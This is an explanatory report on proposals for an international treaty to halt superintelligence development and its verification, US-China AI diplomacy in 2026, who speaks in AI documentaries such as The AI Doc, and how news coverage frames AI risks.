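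Nuclear arms control is the obvious precedent, because enemies who could destroy each other agreed on limits. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their stockpiles and restricted testing, and that under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty most countries gave up nuclear weapons but kept the right to nuclear power. It also cites the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Scher argues only that these examples show an AI treaty isn't a crazy idea, and he acknowledges that they don't make one easy.

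International coordination has also failed badly. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no routine inspections, and then secretly ran a large bioweapons programme for years.

MIRI lists three ways in which AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A bomb cannot improve, copy or launch itself, whereas AI systems are becoming able to do all three. Scientists understand nuclear physics well, but the science of AI is young. States control nuclear weapons, while largely unregulated companies are building AI. MIRI nevertheless regards the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model.

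Scher adds some differences that would make a treaty on AI harder to negotiate. Many people still need persuading that AI is dangerous, while few need persuading about nuclear weapons. Making an AI system more capable also makes it both more useful and more dangerous. Finally, far more money is at stake than in the agreement on the ozone layer. The market for the gases it banned was worth about $10 billion, and Scher's rough guess is that the AI industry is some thirty times larger.

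AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that helps the case for a treaty. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over countries without one, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten its owner too. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's head, Malo Bourgon, says that "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control." This argument will not persuade a president who expects his own engineers to keep control.

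Daniel Kwan, a producer of *The AI Doc*, told the Center for Humane Technology that a nuclear film has one obvious worst case to depict, as *The Day After* did in 1983, but AI touches so much of life that "you could make a million movies". People had also seen photographs of Hiroshima, which have no equivalent for an AI catastrophe.

Kwan's point is also a problem for diplomats, because two governments that both fear AI can want quite different treaties. A government that feared losing control of AI would limit how powerful AI systems can become. One that feared hackers would let companies build whatever they liked, provided they kept it away from criminals.

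### One treaty in detail

The proposal by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed than anything in the films. The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible and sit on a council that governs the agreement. The central rule limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, because systems trained with more operations tend to be more capable.

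| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The limit that Scher and his co-authors set would stop anyone from training another model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. The limit is low because no one knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

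Because inspectors can see chips but not operations, large groups of chips would have to be in monitored buildings, as in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This proposal sets the limit at the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. That fits quite well with the limit on operations. An H100 can do very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would take about two years to reach the forbidden number of operations.

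Large data centres would be easy to find, because companies boast about them and they use enormous amounts of electricity. Scher says one H100 chip uses about as much as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Smaller collections of chips would be harder to find. Governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, spies and whistleblowers. A country that suspected another of hiding a data centre could also demand a challenge inspection, in which inspectors go and look. Scher is unsure whether these methods would find the smaller sites. New chips should be easier to track because, by his estimate, about three factories in the world make their most important component.

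Once inspectors have found a chip, they need to know what it is doing. This is a harder problem than counting missiles, since the same chip can answer homework questions or help to train a superintelligence. Researchers have several ideas:

- Inspectors could repeat a small part of the work that the chips' owner has declared and see whether the results match.
- They could slow the connections between groups of chips. Large training runs need chips to exchange a lot of data, but answering users' questions does not.
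- Manufacturers could build chips that report their own activity, or that stop working unless someone renews a licence every month.

The last idea is the most attractive because it would need the fewest visits by inspectors. But the chips might belong to a government whose excellent hackers could tamper with the reports. Slowing the connections would no longer be effective if companies learned to train AI across many distant sites. Scher says this research is at an early stage, so the first version of the treaty would rely on inspectors with regular access to the buildings.

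Like the book, the proposal forbids research into more efficient methods, which is its most controversial part. Such methods have cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²², and anyone could train it without approval.

The ban on research would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Scher has called this one of the plan's weak points, and it is probably the weakest, because a researcher can develop a new idea without using enough electricity to attract notice.

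Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, then unspecified measures to disrupt their work. The halt would last until researchers had reliably solved alignment problems for years, which could take decades.

*AI 2040*, an essay by the team behind *AI 2027*, proposes a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Several companies in several countries would keep working towards superintelligence and publish nearly everything except the trained models. Governments might accept this milder measure more easily than a halt, but inspectors would have a harder job because they would have to judge whether progress was too fast, rather than whether a forbidden training run had taken place.

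### Objections and replies

Some government will probably cheat, but a treaty can survive some cheating if the cheats are likely to be caught. Suppose neither government in the earlier game fears catastrophe at all. A government that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices. If the other side notices in time and starts racing too, both get 2. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below one half. If there is also a 5% risk of catastrophe, a 16% chance of getting caught is enough to make cheating the worse choice.

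In this way, inspections can support an agreement between governments that neither like nor trust each other, but only if one side notices the other's breach in time. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and they accept that a country that openly left the treaty might need very little time to build a superintelligence.

MIRI responds to the objection that China would never agree to a treaty by saying that China has repeatedly called for international agreements on AI. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But Xi was also promoting open-source AI, which anyone can download, and offering to help developing countries build up their own AI. That kind of cooperation would spread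 the technology that MIRI's treaty would restrict.

Bourgon suggests a modest first deal that addresses this difference. Both governments would stop their companies from releasing certain models for anyone to download, such as those that are very good at hacking. Compliance would be easy to check because anyone can see a public release. But he also explains that China might refuse, because a country that is behind benefits when free models reduce the leader's advantage.

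The question applies to the United States too. Trump said at the November 2026 summit where he met Xi that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Judging by their public statements, China seemed more willing than the United States to accept international rules, though not necessarily rules that limit training.

**A halt would cause deaths.** Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some benefits, though they would allow narrow uses of AI such as self-driving cars. Technology optimists would say the game gives too many points for holding back. If mutual restraint is worth 1 instead of 3 because people die of diseases that AI could have cured, a government should prefer it to racing alone only if the risk exceeds 21%, which is just within Amodei's range.

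Bourgon concedes that governments slowed nuclear power far too much, which he calls a tragedy. This example shows that governments can hold back a profitable technology, but also that they may not know when to stop.

**The treaty would give governments too much power.** It would gather the chips in a few places, monitor training and track researchers. Scher and his co-authors agree that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that racing to build superintelligence is worse because one to ten people could end up controlling it. That reply is strange coming from MIRI, which thinks nobody could control a superintelligence built with current methods. It is also weak if superintelligence is not coming soon, because the surveillance would then bring the public very little benefit.

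Bourgon thinks enforcing a treaty would not require monitoring everyone. Tens of thousands of people have the skills to alter the genes that children inherit, he says, but hardly any do, because other scientists would shun them and they would lose their funding. A similar taboo could develop around superintelligence, though at present people who are good at building powerful AI become rich and admired.

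**Talking about a race can make it worse.** *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warns that describing AI as a contest between countries can encourage people to hurry and to see foreign researchers as enemies, even if no serious race is under way. The game supports this warning, because a government that is sure its rival will race should race as well. A film that presents the other side as unstoppable therefore weakens the case for restraint.

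Campaigners want a treaty because of the AI race, so they can hardly leave it out. But they could spend more time on evidence that rivals sometimes show restraint. *The AI Doc* includes Amodei's line about a train that isn't going to stop, which influencers paid by Build American AI could use to support their own message.

### What companies and governments had agreed by December 2026

Amodei himself called for a slower pace in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This is roughly what the game predicts, because a company can let in evaluators without waiting for its rivals but risks falling behind if it slows down first.

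Later that month, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and gives American companies no assurance about their Chinese competitors.

The term "super intelligence" appears in both the accord and the talks with China, and it can mislead readers because it is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. An American official who mentions an agreement on super intelligence may mean ordinary chatbots or military software.

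At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials think such talks would teach Washington about China's advances and weaknesses. This is a good reason to hold talks even when one government expects the other to cheat.

At a second summit in Washington in September, the two sides set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one calls the technology AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

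In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

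That would be the most substantial agreement so far, but little supports it except Bessent's word. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that it doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting. The Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer, saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

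The AI race continued in the meantime. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. MIRI's plan would also use export controls, but mainly against countries outside the treaty, and the plan requires China to join.

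A few American politicians want much more. After Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay in November on the danger of losing control of AI, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Bourgon's path to a treaty starts with regular talks between the two governments, followed by small agreements, advance notice of large training runs and shared records of where the chips are. The governments now hold such talks, and the incident channel is the kind of small agreement he had in mind. Neither government has publicly offered to declare its training runs or admit the other's inspectors. Bourgon also doubts that the world has ten or twenty years to work up to a treaty slowly.

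Contact between the US and Chinese militaries has grown too. In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described recent meetings on crisis communication and slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs the main issue still unresolved between them.

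## Whom do films present as experts on AI?

Documentaries about AI mainly interview people who build the technology, study it or campaign about it, and rarely the sort of official who prepares a summit between Trump and Xi. *The AI Doc* ends by calling for governments to negotiate, but none of its 35 interviewees is known mainly for negotiating or policing agreements between countries.

### Who speaks in *The AI Doc*?

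The fullest cast list is on the film website Skulljoy. That list is not the film's own credits, but Reed (2026), in *SXSW Review*, gives the same job titles for several of the people listed. The table leaves out Roher, his wife and everyone who appears only in archive footage.

| Role | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of companies | 8 | Sam Altman, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Connor Leahy, Guillaume Verdon, Shaw Walters, Rocky Yu |
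| Company researchers | 5 | Daniel Kokotajlo, Peter Lee, Shane Legg, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever |
| Academics | 7 | Emily Bender, Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Noah Harari, David Evan Harris, Sanmi Koyejo, Deborah Raji, Ramesh Srinivasan |
| Campaigners and nonprofit staff | 10 | Ajeya Cotra, Randima Fernando, Timnit Gebru, Tristan Harris, Dan Hendrycks, Jeffrey Ladish, Jason Matheny, Aza Raskin, Sneha Revanur, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
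| Journalists and broadcasters | 3 | Liv Boeree, Karen Hao, Nitasha Tiku |
| Investors | 2 | Peter Diamandis, Reid Hoffman |

Each person counts once, under the current job given in the list, or the first if there are several. Kokotajlo and Sutskever are listed only as former OpenAI staff, so they count as company researchers. Harari counts as a professor, though most viewers will know him from his books. Diamandis and Hoffman are the least certain placings. They are listed by what they founded, but they count as investors here because both have backed technology companies through venture funds.

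The interviewees are harder to sort by what they argue. In the next table, a person belongs to a group only if someone who reviewed or described the film put them there.

| Group | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk advocates | 8 | Cotra, Tristan Harris, Hendrycks, Kokotajlo, Ladish, Leahy, Raskin, Yudkowsky |
| Present-harm critics | 5 | Bender, Gebru, Hao, David Evan Harris, Raji |
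| Technology optimists | 4 | Daniela Amodei, Diamandis, Hoffman, Verdon |
| Stress both danger and promise | 4 | Altman, Dario Amodei, Hassabis, Matheny |
| Not clear from the reviews | 14 | Everyone else |

A looser rule would change these numbers. Bengio is in the last row, although he is well known for warning about extinction. Lee, Walters and Yu appear beside the optimists in the cast list, which seems to roughly follow the order of the film. If all three are optimists too, there are seven in total.

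Experts who make similar arguments in the film tend to have similar jobs. All four optimists run or invest in companies, six of the eight extinction-risk advocates work for nonprofits, and none of the present-harm critics works for an AI company. A viewer could easily take the film's disagreements for a dispute between professions.

The way the producers found people probably explains much of this. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the producer Ted Tremper sent more than 80 emails to industry leaders and got six replies. Those six helped him reach others, and eventually the chief executives. This method, which researchers call snowball sampling, works well for reaching a closed group, but it tends to find people who know each other. Six of the 35 have worked at OpenAI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *Movie Review: “The AI Doc”* that he knows about half of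 the people in the film.

Daniel Kwan said in Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc* that the team wanted a broad range of voices, "from the critics to the CEOs". The range is broad, but everyone in it already had a position in the argument about AI. A nuclear plant inspector with thirty years' experience, for example, would not have been on Tremper's map.

### Who speaks in the other documentaries?

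*Do You Trust This Computer?* relies even more on people from the industry. The press kit from Film Platform (2018) lists 26 interviewees but gives no job titles. Apple TV's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) and Vice identify some of them, including Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, and David Ferrucci, who led the development of IBM's Watson. Going by their public careers, at least 11 of the 26, including Elon Musk, came from technology companies, six were academics, and four were writers or journalists. Jonathan Nolan was interviewed as co-creator of the science fiction series *Westworld*. The jobs of the other four are less certain.

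Musk, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the author James Barrat are known for warning that AI could escape human control. Ng and the inventor Ray Kurzweil are known as optimists. Others, such as the psychologist Michal Kosinski, have studied what companies can learn from people's data.

*iHuman* features Sutskever, Tegmark and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. Apple TV's *iHuman* (2021) also names Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who writes about technology, and Eleonore Pauwels, who has studied the security risks of new technologies. According to Business Doc Europe's *iHuman* (2019), Schmidhuber is introduced as "the father of AI". Several people have been given versions of that title. The title presents him as an authority on AI in general, including on what should happen to humanity, although his achievements are in getting machines to learn.

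For *Ghost in the Machine*, Veatch interviewed more than 30 journalists, researchers and scholars, in fields from linguistics to philosophy. The film has no executives, and Hyperallergic's *How to Survive AI* (2026) says she deliberately left out anyone with a direct interest in the AI industry. In *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, Bui quotes her explaining that technology executives already fill the newspapers and that she "wouldn't trust a story that featured their voices".

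Veatch also claims that films with such people in them conclude that the industry should carry on as it likes. *The AI Doc* is a counterexample, since it interviews three chief executives and then calls for limits on what they do. Leaving such people out of her own film excludes self-serving claims, but it also means that nobody in it has to answer the best case for building the technology. Almost all her speakers are present-harm critics or close to them, so viewers also don't learn how an extinction-risk advocate would reply.

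### The scientist as a man

Feature films portrayed AI experts long before these documentaries, and mostly as men. For *Who makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal, Drage and colleagues recorded every character who researches or builds AI in 142 influential films featuring it, released between 1920 and 2020. Of the 116 characters they found, nine (8%) were women, compared with about a fifth of the real profession. The first woman was Frau Farbissina, who makes the "fembots" in the 1997 comedy *Austin Powers*.

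Films present several recurring types of AI expert. One is the lone genius, such as Tony Stark in *Iron Man*. Others work for a company or the armed forces, or create artificial life to replace a lost child or lover. The few women often work under a man. Gemma from *M3GAN* is not in the sample, which ends two years before the film's release.

The study is a content analysis, so it does not measure whether these characters discourage women from careers in AI. Its list of influential films also leaves out lesser-known films that may have represented women better.

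Nine of the 35 people interviewed in *The AI Doc* (26%) are women. Diane Becker, one of its producers, pushed for more women and a wider range of speakers. But the film still partly follows the old pattern of showing men as the builders of AI, because only one of the nine women, Daniela Amodei, works for an AI company. Four of the nine are critics who focus on AI's present harms.

### The missing negotiators

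Politicians appear in *The AI Doc* only in archive footage. They include two American senators and Vice President JD Vance, along with a retired admiral who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific. The 35 include no serving regulator, arms-control inspector, specialist in international law or Chinese official. The only speaker based in China seems to be the investor Kai-Fu Lee, also in archive footage.

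Two interviewees come fairly close to being diplomats, though neither has negotiated an arms treaty. Matheny advised the Biden White House on technology and national security before he went to RAND. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which experts write for a large group of governments. The producers filmed more than 40 people, so they may have interviewed a diplomat and cut the scene.

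Much of what viewers hear about coordination comes from people whom an agreement would bind. Hassabis says in the film that coordination would have to be international, and Dario Amodei says that companies need governments' help. Both are probably right. But running a laboratory doesn't teach anyone what China would want in exchange for a limit on training, or what to do when a country refuses to let inspectors in. In 1993, North Korea kept inspectors out of two suspected nuclear waste sites, then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Someone who worked on that case could have told Roher how an agreement starts to fail and what the other countries can do about it.

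A regulator would have helped with a simpler matter, the claim by Leahy, one of the interviewees, that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls this false in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026). Weiss-Blatt quotes Lina Khan, the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying that existing laws cover AI, and lists consumer protection, civil rights and employment law among them. Leahy could reply that those laws mostly govern what companies do with an AI system, while he was talking about whether they may build it. The film does not draw this distinction, which is useful for anyone who wants new rules.

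The lack of Chinese interviewees matters more, because the case for an agreement depends on evidence about what people in Beijing fear. In *The AI Doc*, Americans and Europeans have to guess what those fears are.

Roher had some excuse for not interviewing Chinese officials or arms inspectors. A serving official would probably have read out a prepared statement, and an inspector who has counted missiles may know nothing about chips. But retired inspectors and Chinese academics would have been easier to get. An hour with either would have given viewers more than hope to go on when judging whether an AI treaty can work, though it would not have settled the question.

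### What the order of speakers does

According to Aaronson, the film presents the extinction-risk advocates first, then the optimists, then the present-harm critics, and finally the chief executives. Harari appears occasionally in between.

The experts who appear first in the film set the question by which viewers judge later ones. Yudkowsky predicts that everyone will die, so viewers then judge Diamandis by whether he has an answer to that. Nobody asks Yudkowsky to answer Bender, because she appears after him. Fortune (2026) describes Yudkowsky and Diamandis as the film's darkest and brightest voices, and neither runs a laboratory that trains the leading AI models.

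The executives have a different advantage, which is that Roher goes to them last, after all the others have disagreed, as though they could settle the matter. They do have the power to settle some of it, but power is easy to mistake for knowledge. Altman cannot know any better than Bengio whether a superintelligence would obey him.

Tristan Harris may benefit most from how the film arranges its speakers. According to Techdirt, it places him between the two main camps and closes with his call to action, with a code on screen that leads to a website. A speaker who grants that both sides have a point sounds neutral, even when he has his own campaign. Three of the 35 interviewees co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which helped start the project, and another three work at Anthropic.

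Nobody seems to have tested whether the order of the film's interviews affects whom audiences trust. Reed found it hard to keep track of who was saying what, which would weaken any such effect. Aaronson's 13-year-old daughter was not impressed by anyone's position in the film. She said many interviewees seemed like hippies "who don't know what AI will do any more than I know".

### Is *The AI Doc* balanced?

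Critics accuse the film of false balance, but they disagree about whom it favours. TheWrap complains that it gives equal credence to both sides without addressing the "gigantic conflict of interest" of Altman, Amodei and other company representatives. In *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, published in The Verge, Pulliam-Moore (2026) thinks the filmmakers had too much access and too little thought. He says that both camps make extreme predictions at length with little challenge, so the first half is like an overlong advertisement for AI.

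Techdirt complains that the film lends respectability to extinction-risk advocates, which is the opposite of TheWrap's complaint. Weiss-Blatt describes Yudkowsky as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction and objects to the film putting him next to Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist.

The cast list contradicts that comparison. Li appears only in archive footage, as does Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who shares much of Yudkowsky's worry. Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, gave an interview. Many scientists think that extinction is unlikely, but the disagreement is not between scientists and novelists.

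If TheWrap means that the film features equal numbers from each side, it is wrong, since reviewers identify twice as many extinction-risk advocates as optimists. The two groups may still get equal screen time, but nobody has published a count of the minutes. The film handles conflicts of interest better than TheWrap suggests, because it spends a good while on how competition pushes companies to take risks, but it doesn't press the executives hard on this. Hyperallergic notes that Roher congratulates Altman on his coming baby but doesn't press him on anything significant, including labour, deepfakes and the environment. Aaronson's wife, Dana, thought Roher wasted the chance to ask deeper questions.

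Jonathan Wang, one of the producers, defends the film by saying that Roher was good at stopping people who got too complicated and asking exactly what they meant. Such questions clear up jargon, but they don't establish whether a statement is true. Tallerico, in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, approves of Roher leaving the statements to the experts, but that works only if someone checks them.

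Techdirt gives an example from the present-harm critics too. Hao warns in the film that data centres could cause people to run out of drinking water. Weiss-Blatt replies that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500, and that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year, while the county's golf courses used 29 billion. These numbers are a good reason to doubt that data centres are using up Arizona's water. Data centres could still cause a shortage in a town with a small supply, which is the sort of case Hao would need to show.

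thezvi reports that people in opposed camps, including Verdon, found the film fair. Bensinger and Beckeck, in *“The AI Doc” is coming out March 26*, call it excellent, and Bensinger works at MIRI. thezvi adds that those who call the film propaganda cannot agree on what it is propaganda for.

This is decent evidence that Roher did not distort what the two camps told him, since interviewees are the best judges of that. It is much weaker evidence that he gave each view the time it deserved, because both camps had reason to be pleased with plenty of screen time and gentle questions. thezvi names no present-harm critic among the film's admirers. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) describes a May 2026 screening where a panel of academics, whose concerns were mostly similar to those critics', agreed that the film brought in diverse voices but amplified hype and anxiety.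 So two of the three groups seem satisfied, and the unhappy group is the one that appears third and engages most briefly with the others.

Weiss-Blatt's best point is that viewers do not learn what two of the speakers have said elsewhere, which is that Yudkowsky would enforce a halt with air strikes and that Leahy has proposed a 20-year pause. She thinks the omission makes both men look more moderate than they are. It also leaves the film without the most detailed plans for coordination that any of its interviewees had to offer. Hearing those plans might have appalled viewers, but they would have known what they were being asked to consider.

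### Are the warnings marketing?

Pulliam-Moore calls predictions of doom one of the most prominent forms of advertising by AI companies. A chief executive who says his product could end the world is also saying that it is extremely powerful, which may attract investors and customers. Such warnings may also lead to rules that only a large company can afford to follow.

The claim that fear helps sell AI fits some of what executives say, but it fits *The AI Doc* badly. Pulliam-Moore picks out Harris and Raskin as the speakers predicting collapse, and neither sells AI models. The people who do sell them are more reassuring. Altman says he isn't scared to have a child, and thezvi was struck that Daniela Amodei spent nearly all her time on the benefits. Altman also passed up a chance to stoke fear before a large audience when a Fox News interviewer asked him about AI making its own decisions and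 telling people they were no longer in charge. He said things did not seem to be heading that way.

Many of the people who warn about AI have no share in the profits, or have risked losing one. Of the film's eight identified extinction-risk advocates, only Leahy runs an AI company. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this put shares worth most of his family's wealth at risk. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely. Yudkowsky wants every leading AI company to stop its main work, which would not make sense as marketing for any of them.

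Campaigners have interests too, since they need donations and some sell books. According to Techdirt, the Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly to help people worried about extinction agree on a message. Harris says he has no financial stake in the film's success, though his organisation may still gain from the attention.

The Dartmouth panel's version of the objection is harder to answer because it concerns effects, not motives. The panellists said that hype and anxiety help AI companies by bringing in investment, contracts and users. Someone with no stake in those companies could help them this way by accident. But the panel offered no figures, and the same fear could also lead a voter to support a ban. Even if Yudkowsky's prediction does help sell AI, it is no less likely to be true, and the only way to judge it is to look at his reasons.

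## How do news reports frame AI risk, and whom do they quote?

News reports on AI's dangers mostly cover jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination. In a count covering 27 countries, only about one in fourteen of the articles that reported any harm mentioned extinction or a similar threat to humanity. Most studies of sources find that reporters quote people from companies most often, though German newspapers quoted scientists about as often as businesspeople. These studies count risks or speakers, not remedies, so it is harder to say how often reporters mention a treaty.

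### Extinction trails jobs and discrimination

That count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which drew on 42,853 English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, did most of the reading. It found 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm, summarised each harm in a sentence and sorted the summaries into categories. One article could report several harms, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

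| Category | Share of articles reporting a harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, unstable markets, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Relying too much on AI, damage to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse images, sexual deepfakes, help with making weapons |
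| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Electricity and water use, mining for metals |

Economic harms appeared in 25.3% of these articles, three and a half times as many as existential harms did. Discrimination and bias appeared in 13%. Existential harms appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI coverage the researchers collected.

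These figures are evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction crowds present harms out of the news. Environmental harm is an exception, since existential risks received nearly four times as much coverage as AI's use of energy, water and metals. Karen Hao and Emily Bender, who talk about data centres in *The AI Doc*, would have good reason to complain about that.

The existential category also covers more than extinction. It includes wars that follow a loss of control, and AI systems that act against human interests without necessarily killing everyone. But an article about a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon would probably count under content safety, even if the weapon could kill millions.

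Articles published since October 2024 might give a different result. The sample ends before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *The AI Doc* and the AI break-ins of 2026, all of which gave reporters new reasons to write about losing control of AI.

### Countries and political leanings

Europe and the Middle East had the highest share of articles on existential risk, at 9%, compared with 6.7% in North America, and Africa had the lowest. Societal risks ranked first and legal risks second in every region. Allaham and colleagues suggest this may be because technology companies and shared ideas of what makes a good story influence newsrooms everywhere. The sample contains only English-language articles, which may also make countries look more alike than they are. English and Hindi newspapers in India, for example, could emphasize quite different risks.

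*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), another study by the same researchers, looked more closely at six countries. It analysed 12,385 articles that reported harms, using a different set of categories. The articles came from the same news database and the same period as those in the first study, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
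|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

South African outlets gave by far the most attention to economic and environmental harm, while British and Australian outlets gave slightly more attention to the use of AI for disinformation or cyberattacks. In every category except privacy and security, the differences between countries were larger than chance would easily explain. But the statistical test treats each article as separate evidence, and articles from the same newspaper tend to resemble each other, so the result is probably less certain than it looks.

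This set of categories puts human extinction under the safety and failures of AI systems, along with much more ordinary faults. About a fifth of American articles and a slightly larger share of Israeli ones reported something in that category, but those figures give little indication of how many discussed extinction.

Coverage also varies with an outlet's political leaning. In the 27-country sample, 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets covered existential risk, against 6.8% from left-wing ones. Environmental risk appeared in 0.7% of articles from right-wing outlets and 2.4% from left-wing ones. Outlets that the rating service the researchers used considered least biased reported fewer risks of nearly every kind.

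Some of the larger gaps are based on very few articles. In Oceania, 23.1% of articles from right-wing outlets covered existential risk, the highest figure for any group, but the sample contained very little from such outlets. The Middle Eastern sample had only one left-wing article.

The American figures are more reliable because they cover 7,893 articles from 69 outlets, although only about 460 came from outlets rated as right-wing. Of the articles from right-wing outlets, 36.1% reported discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9% of those from left-wing outlets. These percentages alone don't show that conservative journalists worry more about racist algorithms.

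GPT-4o put different kinds of stories from right-wing and left-wing outlets in one category. This was correct by the rules it was given, though the two sides would want nearly opposite remedies. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT's answers might be skewed against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a woman eight months pregnant whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software picked her out.

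Allaham and colleagues report a similar divide in coverage of AI safety. Right-wing outlets concentrated on AI that could cause mass harm or extinction, while left-wing outlets wrote about systems that don't work well enough, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. Conservative readers may therefore be more familiar than liberal ones with the danger that a treaty on superintelligence would address, but they wouldn't necessarily support the treaty.

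### What automated coding can get wrong

The researchers had good reason to use a language model, since 42,853 articles would be hard for any team to read. To check the model's work, two people sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand. They agreed almost perfectly with each other but much less often with GPT-4o, which scored an average of 0.60 across the categories on a scale where 1 is perfect.

That score reflects both the harms a model misses in a category and those it wrongly puts there. Allaham and colleagues kept only the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the harms that belonged there. In some of these, only between 60% and 70% of the harms it put in the category matched the human coders' choices.

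Suppose 100 harms belong in a category. GPT-4o finds 70 of them and adds 38 that belong elsewhere, for a total of 108. The total is nearly right, although more than a third of the harms in it are mislabeled. The share for the whole world could therefore be fairly accurate even if many individual labels are not. Comparisons between small groups are riskier, because missed harms and wrongly added ones may not cancel out within each group.

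The researchers reply that most disagreements were matters of judgement, in which GPT-4o chose another plausible category. They considered 155 of the 1,060 labels (14.6%) plainly wrong. The six-country study scored much higher, at 0.90, but it used seven broad categories and only 300 test cases, too few to include many examples of the rarer risks.

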